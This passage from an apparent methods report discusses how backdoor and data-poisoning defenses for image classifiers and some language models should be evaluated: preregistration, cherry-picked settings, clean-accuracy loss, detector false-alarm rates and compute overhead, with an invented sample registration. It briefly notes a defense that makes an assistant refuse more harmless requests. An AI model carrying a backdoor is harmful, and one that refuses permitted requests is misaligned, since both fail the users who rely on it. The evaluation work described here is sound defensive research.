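The *SoK* reruns used five attacks, four poisoning rates, four architectures and three datasets, which make 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 possible settings. Suppose a useless defense appears to work in 5% of settings by chance, perhaps because some training runs happen to produce a weak backdoor. Its inventors could expect about 12 flattering results from the full grid, enough to fill the main table of a paper. They wouldn't even have to search that far. In 20 independent settings, the chance of at least one apparent success is

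1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The 64% figure assumes that the settings are independent, meaning that success in one makes success in another neither more nor less likely. Real settings overlap, since many share a dataset or an architecture, and a defense that does well at a poisoning rate of 1% will often do well at 5% too. If the 20 settings formed four groups of five, with results always agreeing within each group, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all 20 always agreed, it would be 5%. The chance could exceed 64% only if success in one setting made success in others less likely, which is implausible for defenses, so 64% is probably too high for a real grid. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* describes the same pattern in clinical trials, where the risk of a false success grows with the number of outcomes and shrinks as they become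 more closely related.

The 5% is also an assumption. It would be higher in a grid with many settings where the attack fails even without a defense, as Narcissus does on MNIST.

The Šidák adjustment, set out in *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials*, corrects for multiple chances by making the standard for each outcome stricter. With 20 independent settings, a useless defense would have only a 0.26% chance of passing in each. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* instead proposes requiring a minimum number of successes, which would be four for 20 independent settings. A useless defense would reach that minimum only 1.6% of the time. But readers can't apply either correction unless they know how many settings the authors tried.

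Selecting which datasets to report can make a worse method look better, as two papers on time series show. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a popular collection of datasets, tests a deliberately bad method that throws away the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method performs poorly across the whole collection, but it beat the standard method on all 20 datasets that the paper picked to make its point. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two well-known algorithms on 66 datasets. One was better on average, but a researcher who reported only five chosen datasets could make the other look better.

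Few authors would have time to run all 240 settings. With five runs of each, a single defense would take about 73 days at the average speed of the *SoK* reruns. A smaller grid can work well if the authors choose it by a stated rule. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), five of 112 time-series datasets were enough to rank methods almost the same way as the full set, with a correlation of 0.95. For recommender systems, careful selection was hardly better than a random choice. A random choice would still prevent cherry-picking if the authors couldn't repeat the draw. They could register the full list of settings and use a public lottery result from the following week to choose which ones to run.

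### What authors can fix, and when

| Item | When authors can fix it | What they can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome and threshold | Before development | – |
| Attacks | Before development, for known attacks | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| Datasets and models | Before development | – |
| Poisoning rates | Before development | – |
| Hyperparameters | The rule before development, the values only before the final test | – |
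| Tuning of rival methods | Only before the final test | Their own greater familiarity with the new method |
| Number of runs | Only before the final test | – |
| Failed runs | The rule only before the final test | Which runs will fail |
| Deviations | The procedure before development | The deviations themselves |

Authors can fix an item before development if they can specify it without knowing how their method will work. Hofman and colleagues make a similar division with two forms, one to fill in before training and one before the test.

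Researchers should base the threshold for success on what a user could tolerate, which they can judge before they have a method. If they set it later, they may be tempted to place it just above whatever attack success rate (ASR) their method achieves. "ASR below 15%" is also too vague. The EQUATOR Network's CONSORT checklist has four parts for each outcome, all of which apply to ASR. The variable could be the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class. The metric could be the final value rather than the fall from the starting value. The method of aggregation could be the mean of five runs, and the time point could be when the defense finishes. With that definition, developers could not change which images they count after the test.

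Abad and colleagues recommend prioritizing variety over number when choosing attacks. They suggest combining established attacks with recent ones, and including triggers that work through the image, the model's internal features and its weights. Testing five attacks that all add a visible patch would show little more than testing one. Authors can't list future attacks, but they can register a rule for choosing one, or the limits on an adaptive attacker.

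The same guideline covers datasets and models. Abad and colleagues suggest using both simple and difficult datasets, and models from different families, such as a convolutional network and a transformer. Variety matters because a method's ranking can depend on the dataset. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), methods for predicting how long patients will survive ranked markedly differently on datasets with fewer than 5,000 cases than on larger ones. Researchers should also include at least one dataset they haven't used while developing the defense.

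Poisoning rates are easy to fix in advance because the field already has conventions. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% are the most common rates. About 5% of defense papers use a rate of 0.5%, and about 10% use 20%. The plan has to allow for impossible combinations of attack, dataset and rate. On ImageNet-1K, for example, a clean-label attack can't reach even the lowest of these rates, because the target class makes up only about 0.1% of the images.

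Hyperparameters are settings the authors choose, such as how long a defense retrains the model. Authors find good values during development, so at the start they can register only a rule for choosing them. The rule should use only information a real defender would have. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so authors shouldn't pick the values that give the lowest ASR in the final test.

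Comparisons with rival methods are often unfair because authors usually tune their own method more carefully. Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defense or giving each the same tuning effort. Default settings still favour the new defense if its authors chose them after months of tuning on the attacks used in the test. Matching the number of tuning runs is fairer, though the authors will still understand their own method best. Abad and colleagues also propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to report. Authors would then not need to run the rival methods themselves, but the field would have to agree on the list and someone would have to maintain it.

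The right number of runs depends on how much the results vary, which authors learn only during development. Suppose a defense has a true average ASR of 10% against each of four attacks, its results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the plan requires an average of at most 15% against every attack. If the averages are independent and normally distributed, this good defense would pass only about 57% of the time with five runs per attack and about 79% of the time with ten. However many runs they plan, authors should commit to reporting the mean and standard deviation, as Abad and colleagues recommend.

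Whether a study counts failed runs can change its result substantially. If a defense finishes six out of ten runs with an ASR of 5% and times out on the other four, leaving models with an ASR of 95%, the average is 5% without the failed runs and 41% with them. Under CONSORT, trial researchers address the equivalent problem by defining who belongs in each analysis, explaining how they handled missing data, and giving the reasons for any losses. A defense plan also needs a rule for attacks that fail even without a defense.

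Authors can prevent some deviations by planning for likely problems. PREP-Eval (Carro et al.) has evaluators list what might go wrong and write a contingency plan for each risk. If the plan already includes a procedure for replacing an unavailable dataset, following it is not a deviation. For anything unforeseen, authors can promise to report the registered outcome as well as the new one.

### Primary outcomes for removal methods and detectors

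The plan for a method that removes backdoors must define success as both a low ASR and little loss of clean accuracy. Otherwise, a defense like Defense B could count as a success on ASR alone. Of the 11 defenses in the earlier CIFAR-100 table, only two, AIBD and Trap and Replace, left an average ASR below 20% at a poisoning rate of 1%. Both lost more than 15 points of clean accuracy compared with the undefended model, so neither would have met a joint standard in that rerun.

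In clinical trials, outcomes are called co-primary when a treatment must succeed on all of them. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* explains that they need no correction for multiple chances, because extra conditions only make a false success less likely. However, researchers also miss more treatments that work. According to *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a benefit on each of two unrelated outcomes has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Defense researchers can raise that chance with more runs, which is far easier than recruiting more patients.

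Plans with several primary outcomes often don't specify whether all of them must succeed or just one. *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials* examined 29 trials that clearly stated several primary outcomes. Only three described them as co-primary, and most of the 29 did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Detectors need a different primary outcome. A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Abad and colleagues list six common measures of detection, including accuracy, precision and the area under the ROC curve, and some papers add their own. An author who computes all of them can choose the one with the best result afterwards.

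Some of these measures also depend on the mix of models in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the test models have backdoors, its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 95%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision falls to about 15% if only one model in 100 has a backdoor, which might be more realistic for a public repository.

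A better primary outcome is therefore the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 5%. Researchers should set the detector's alarm threshold on one group of clean models and then measure both rates on new models. They also need enough clean models, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 20 of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. For a detector that checks every user input, 5% would probably be too high, and the plan should set a lower rate.

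### A sample registration

The following registration is invented, and no registry or conference uses this form. It covers an imaginary post-training defense called Resettle, which resets the parts of a model that clean images rarely activate, then retrains them on 1,000 clean images. Its developers file the plan after freezing the code and before the final test.

| Entry | Registered plan |
|---|---|
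| Claim | Resettle removes backdoors from image classifiers at little cost in clean accuracy. |
| Development history | 60 runs, all on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, against BadNets and Blended. No runs on the datasets below. |
| Primary outcome | ASR and loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 1%. ASR is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class. The loss is in percentage points, compared with the same model before the defense. |
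| Threshold | For each of the four attacks, a mean ASR of at most 15% and a mean loss of at most 3 points. All eight conditions must hold. |
| Attacks | BadNets, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, using their public code. |
| Datasets and models | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K; ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. |
| Poisoning rates | 1% and 5%, plus a no-attack test. Narcissus only on CIFAR-100 and only at 1%. |
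| Hyperparameters | The values in the frozen code, for every setting. No tuning after registration. |
| Rival methods | NAD and I-BAU, with 60 tuning runs each on the development data and attacks. |
| Number of runs | Five per setting, each on a newly trained model. Report the mean and standard deviation. |
| Failed runs | A run that exceeds 10 hours or the available memory counts with the undefended model's ASR. Repeat a run once after a hardware fault. |
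| Failed attacks | If the undefended ASR is below 50%, retrain up to three times. If it stays below 50%, report the setting but leave it out of the primary outcome. |
| Secondary outcomes | All other settings, clean accuracy in the no-attack test, and execution time with and without the defense. |
| Adaptive attack | A separate test by an outside group, with its own registration. |
| Deviations | List each change with its date, its reason and whether the team had seen the results. Report the registered primary outcome in any case. |

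The plan contains 30 settings: 24 for the first three attacks, two for Narcissus and four without an attack. At the average speed of the *SoK* reruns, testing Resettle would take about nine days on one machine, and testing the two rivals as well would bring the total to about 27 days. That is a substantial amount of computing time, but feasible for many research groups.

The entries on varied attacks, datasets and models, equal tuning effort, repeated runs, the no-attack test, execution time and the adaptive attack follow the guidelines of Abad and colleagues. The 10-hour limit is the one they considered reasonable in their own experiments. The entries on numerical success criteria, plans for failures and explanations of deviations follow PREP-Eval. The development history entry comes from Vaccaro's registration form, and the practice of defining the outcome precisely comes from CONSORT.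 The thresholds and the number of runs are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own.

### Three papers from the same experiment

Suppose the final test gives the following results on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over both models:

| Attack | ASR after Resettle | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3% | 2 points |
| WaNet | 7% | 2 points |
| AdvDoor | 10% | 2 points |
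| Narcissus | 36% | 2 points |

Resettle has failed its registered test, because 36% is above the limit of 15%. Its developers could write three quite different papers about it.

In the first, they follow the plan. They state in the abstract that Resettle missed its target because Narcissus still succeeded 36% of the time, and that ASR was at most 10% against the other three attacks. They report all 30 settings. They can still suggest that Resettle works against dirty-label attacks, a group that includes the other three, but only as an idea for a new test. A user who mainly fears such attacks might find the defense worth trying.

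In the second paper, the developers change the outcome openly. They report that Resettle missed the registered target, disclose that they changed the outcome after seeing the results, and argue that the average over all four attacks is a better measure. That average is 14%, which is within the limit. The argument is weak because a real attacker can choose Narcissus every time, but the paper gives readers enough information to reject it. The COMPare team counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, so it would have accepted this one. Even so, the 14% is weaker evidence than a result that met a target set in advance.

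The third paper switches outcomes without disclosing it. Its abstract reports that Resettle "reduces ASR to 7% on average across three attacks, with a 2-point loss of clean accuracy". The paper never mentions Narcissus, and it cites its registration number as a sign of rigour. Every figure is correct, and another team that ran the published code would get similar ones. The paper would also satisfy a checklist that required ASR, clean accuracy, execution time and repeated runs.

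Readers can detect the omission only by checking the registry entry. The entry names four attacks, so a reviewer who opened it could find the missing one within minutes. If the developers had registered only "ASR against common attacks", the third paper would have matched its plan.

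## Whether clean accuracy and compute cost can be required

Resettle included clean accuracy and execution time in its plan without being required to. A conference that required both from every defense paper would have to define them precisely enough that two teams testing the same defense would report comparable figures. Clean accuracy is easier to define. Conferences have asked authors about compute for years, but mostly about how much the research used, which is of little help to someone deciding whether to run the defense.

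### Two losses of clean accuracy

A defense can lower clean accuracy by different amounts depending on whether the model has a backdoor. If A is clean accuracy on a fixed set of test images, the two losses are:

Loss without a backdoor = A(clean data, no defense) − A(clean data, defense)

Loss with a backdoor = A(poisoned data, no defense) − A(poisoned data, defense)

"Clean data" and "poisoned data" refer to the data the model was trained on. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the defended model's clean accuracy without a backdoor. This is only half of the first formula, so readers also need the same figure for the undefended model.

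The clean accuracy a defense loses when its training data is poisoned does not predict how much it loses when the data is clean, or vice versa. In the reruns, Anti-Backdoor Learning preserved clean accuracy only when there was no backdoor, while CBD did better on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 1% than on clean data. A paper that reported only the smaller loss could make either defense seem to preserve clean accuracy much better than it does.

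Some researchers merge clean accuracy and ASR into one score, which can hide a large loss. Wu and colleagues use a defense effectiveness rate (DER) in BackdoorBench:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

Both falls are fractions measured from the undefended backdoored model, so a defense that does nothing scores 0.5. In the invented truck example, Defense A scores (0.92 − 0.05 + 1) / 2, or about 0.94. Defense B, which labels every photograph "cat", scores (0.97 − 0.84 + 1) / 2, or about 0.57, so a useless model scores higher than no defense. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* uses a different combined score with a similar weakness. I-BAU scores 0.79 on it against the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. A rule should therefore require the separate figures, whatever else authors report.

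Authors must also train the undefended model fully, or the comparison will hide the damage, as happened with the faulty schedules in BackdoorBench.

### Detectors and language models

For a detector that scans finished models, the false-alarm rate on clean models is the equivalent of the accuracy lost when there is no backdoor. For a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, the loss can be measured in clean accuracy by counting each rejected ordinary input as an error. If a model is right 94% of the time and the filter rejects 5% of ordinary inputs at random, users get a correct answer about 89% of the time (0.95 × 94%).

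Clean accuracy carries over directly to language models that classify text. *P2P* (2025), which proposes a defense for language models, reports it alongside ASR for six attacks. A general-purpose assistant has no single accuracy, so its developers would need a fixed set of ordinary tests, such as answering questions, summarising and writing code. They should report each test separately, because a 10-point drop on one of 20 tests lowers the average by only half a point.

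An assistant can also become less useful by refusing more often. A defense that makes a model more sensitive to unusual phrases might lead it to refuse harmless requests, and a test of factual knowledge could miss this. Developers could send the same 1,000 harmless requests to the model with and without the defense. If refusals rose from 20 without the defense to 70 with it, the refusal rate would have risen by five percentage points. Someone has to judge what counts as a refusal, so the plan should include the requests and the rule for identifying refusals.

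### Naming the largest acceptable loss

Reporting a loss doesn't show whether it is small enough to accept. Drug researchers face a similar question when a new drug has some advantage over an existing one, such as being easier to take, and they want to show that it is not much less effective. Before the trial, they name the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin.

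Suppose the developers of two defenses each set a margin of two points for the loss without a backdoor, and each compare five pairs of models:

| | Mean loss | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | Result with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense C | 1.0 point | 0.6 points | 0.3 to 1.7 | Passes |
| Defense D | 1.0 point | 1.5 points | −0.9 to 2.9 | Fails |

An ordinary significance test would give nearly the opposite impression. Defense C's interval excludes zero, so its paper would have to report a significant loss. Defense D's paper could report "no significant loss", although the true loss might be almost three points, because its results are noisy and its runs are few. With a margin, noise makes it harder to pass, which gives researchers a reason to do more runs. If Defense D had the same mean and standard deviation over 15 pairs, the upper end of its interval would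 be about 1.8 points and it would pass.

The margin for lost clean accuracy, like any other threshold, has to be set before the results are known. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports that its defense lowers clean accuracy by less than 2% against dirty-label attacks, compared with training without a defense. That is useful, but if the worst loss had been 2.6 points, the paper could have reported "less than 3%" instead.

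A conference probably shouldn't set the same margin for lost clean accuracy for all papers. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, while a fall from 60% to 58% increases it by only 5%. The acceptable loss also depends on whether the model sorts holiday photographs or reads road signs. Organisers could instead require authors to register and justify a margin before the test.

### What a defense costs to run

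The basic measure of compute cost is the overhead ratio:

Overhead = time with the defense / time without it, on the same hardware

Training takes 90 minutes with Defense A and 60 without it, so the overhead is 1.5. Measuring both times on the same hardware removes most of the effect of machine speed on this ratio, but not all of it. Suppose the additional 30 minutes run on an ordinary processor and the rest on a graphics processor (GPU). With a GPU twice as fast, training would take 60 minutes with the defense and 30 without it, and the overhead would be 2. Authors should therefore name the hardware and report both times as well as the ratio.

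The right baseline depends on when the defense runs. For a defense that changes training, the baseline is ordinary training time. Someone who downloads a finished model has no training time to compare against, so the hours the defense adds are more informative than a ratio. For a defense that checks every input, the baseline is the time the model takes to answer one. A defense that adds 30 minutes once and a filter that adds 20 milliseconds to each input take the same total time after 90,000 inputs. After that the filter takes longer, and a busy service might process that many inputs within a day.

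Authors should report peak memory as well as time, because a defense may need more memory than the user's machine has. Many defenses also need auxiliary models, and Abad and colleagues note that the defender often has to train these from scratch. If Defense A needed ten such models and each took an hour to train, its overhead would rise from 1.5 to 11.5. A user who could reuse the models for later jobs would train them only once, so authors should report that training time separately.

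A defense's overhead includes any tuning the user has to do. If the defense works only after the user has tried 20 settings on each new model, the time for all 20 counts. Tuning that the developers did once, producing settings that work elsewhere, is part of the research and belongs in the plan's development history.

Timeouts need a rule too, because leaving them out makes slow defenses look faster than they are. Suppose six of ten runs finish in two hours each and four reach a limit of ten hours. The average is two hours if the timeouts are excluded and at least 5.2 hours if they are included. Authors should report the limit, the number of runs that reached it, and the average as "at least 5.2 hours". If a run fails for lack of memory, they should report the failure and the memory available. The 170-day total for the *SoK* reruns has the same problem, since it covers only successful runs.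 The average attempt therefore took longer than the hour and a half that the total implies.

### What conferences ask for now

Language-processing conferences have asked about running time since 2020. The 2021 version of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) *Reproducibility Checklist* let authors give estimated energy use instead. That checklist grew out of a 2019 paper called *Show Your Work* and is the basis for part of the current checklist at ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several of these conferences.

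Hardware reporting has since improved. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three of these conferences. The share that reported both the model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. The checklists may have helped, but authors also had more reason to mention hardware as language models grew. Readers can't work out from a list of GPUs how long the experiments took.

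Papers report running times much less often. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at about 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. They found inference times, meaning how long a finished model takes to answer, in about 13%. The true share is probably higher, because the language model they used to extract the data missed many figures that human readers could find. They also found that conferences with compute reporting requirements tended to have higher reporting rates for GPU details, though these conferences may differ in other ways.

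Even when papers report compute, the figures can be incomplete. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number of GPUs with the number the first author gave them. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some respondents suggested that the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the paper.

Two of the conferences in the *SoK* survey have relevant rules for 2026. NeurIPS asks whether the paper gives enough information on hardware, memory and execution time "needed to reproduce the experiments". *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reprints a version with the same wording. Authors should also give the compute for each run and estimate the total. The conference publishes the answers with the paper, but it tells reviewers in its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) that answering "no" to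 some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced a separate Compute Reporting Form as a pilot. Every author must submit it, but only the hardware section and a final verification are required, which together take about five minutes. One optional section covers the compute needed to train and evaluate the final model and the strongest baseline. Another covers the compute used in total development, including failed attempts. For a defense paper, the strongest baseline would probably be a rival defense, so even a complete form might not show how much compute the defense adds compared with using no defense.

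Authors who prefer not to share the data can explain why on the form, and competitive concerns are an accepted reason. Reviewers never see the answers, and the organisers plan to publish only aggregated results. This suits the form's purpose, which is to study unequal access to computing, but it doesn't help readers find out how long a particular defense takes to run.

### Why defense papers still omit execution time

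The *SoK* survey includes 43 NeurIPS papers from 2021, when the conference adopted its broader checklist, through 2024. About nine papers in the whole survey report execution time. Even if all nine were among those 43, about four in five of the papers subject to the checklist would still have omitted execution time.

The wording of the checklist question is part of the problem, since authors can answer it with the total hours for a whole project. They can also give very little detail. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), a paper on testing video generators, answers "yes" on compute, explaining that the model settings are in the appendix and that the resources are "rather small" because the work involved no training. The answer itself gives no hours, memory or type of machine.

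Authors also face little pressure to do better. NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, where a runtime table would often go. Some conferences asked for even less. When Magnusson and colleagues compared the rules in 2023, CVPR provided a checklist but did not collect the answers. Few authors seem to have been asked directly to report the overhead, so the low figure is poor evidence that they would resist such a request.

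### Small research groups and page limits

The main objection to compulsory compute reporting is that it could hurt researchers with little hardware. The newsletter writer mlhonk reports in *CVPR 2026 Recap* that the CVPR form results showed a strong correlation between acceptance and the number of GPUs. mlhonk attributes this to teams who run more experiments being more likely to find something that works. Citations seem to depend less on hardware. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability had at least 84% of total GPU capability each year but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

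Reviewers might hold it against a team that it used little compute during development, which is a good reason to hide that figure from them, as CVPR does. But reviewers need to see the overhead of the finished defense, because it tells them how much extra compute users will need. Publishing the overhead could also help a small group whose defense takes little compute to run.

Measuring the overhead requires almost no extra computing, since authors can time the defense runs they already have to do. The no-attack test requires extra runs, which account for four of the 30 settings in the Resettle plan. Authors without enough compute for all four could run the test only on their smallest dataset, although the accuracy loss on small images may be a poor guide to the loss on large ones.

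Page limits are a weaker objection. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text but doesn't count the checklist or appendices, and a seven-row table would fit even in the main text. CVPR estimates that its optional section on compute costs takes 10 to 15 minutes to fill in.

### A question, a table or a test run

Organisers could enforce the reporting of clean accuracy and compute cost by adding a question to the checklist, requiring a table of results, or having someone run the code.

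A better question would take almost no effort and might ask where the paper reports the loss of clean accuracy when there is no backdoor and the compute overhead measured on the same hardware. Authors would at least know what the conference expected them to report. But in both medicine and machine learning, authors have often completed such forms carelessly when nobody checked them.

A compulsory table asks for the figures themselves. For Defense A it might look like this, with the new figures invented as well:

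| | No defense | Defense A | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no backdoor | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| Clean accuracy, backdoor | 94% | 89% | 5 points |
| Training time | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.5 times |
| Time per image | 2 ms | 2 ms | None |
| Peak memory | 8 GB | 12 GB | 1.5 times |
| Extra models to train | 0 | 0 | None |
| Unfinished runs | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | None |

Software can spot an empty cell, so the conference could return an incomplete table before review. Papers on detectors would report false-alarm rates instead of accuracy, and a reviewer would have to confirm that the exception was justified. The figures in a complete table may still be wrong, and authors may choose the dataset on which their defense loses the least accuracy or uses the least compute. Organisers could limit that choice by naming a standard dataset and model, which would also make papers comparable.

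A checker can catch wrong figures by running the code. The checker would train two models on clean data on the same machine, one with the defense and one without, and compare accuracy and time. Choosing the dataset from a short list after the authors had submitted their code would make it harder for them to prepare a case that favors their defense.

Tests of image models need only modest computing. The nine conferences in the survey published 48 defense papers in 2024. At the average speed of the *SoK* reruns, two runs for each paper would take about six days on one machine. Installing other people's code would take much more of a checker's time, and tests of large language models would need far more computing.

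Security conferences already have committees that run authors' code after acceptance, and these committees could add the two runs to their work. AI conferences would have to create such committees. NeurIPS would also have to change its rule that reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for not including code unless the code is central to the contribution. It has a precedent in its evaluations and datasets track, where authors who submit code must provide it in final form by the paper deadline.

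One conference could introduce the table without waiting for the others. Authors might avoid a conference that made them register a plan before testing, but few would decide against submitting to NeurIPS because of a seven-row table. The conference could require the table with every submission and run the code only for provisionally accepted papers, when it could still withhold publication.
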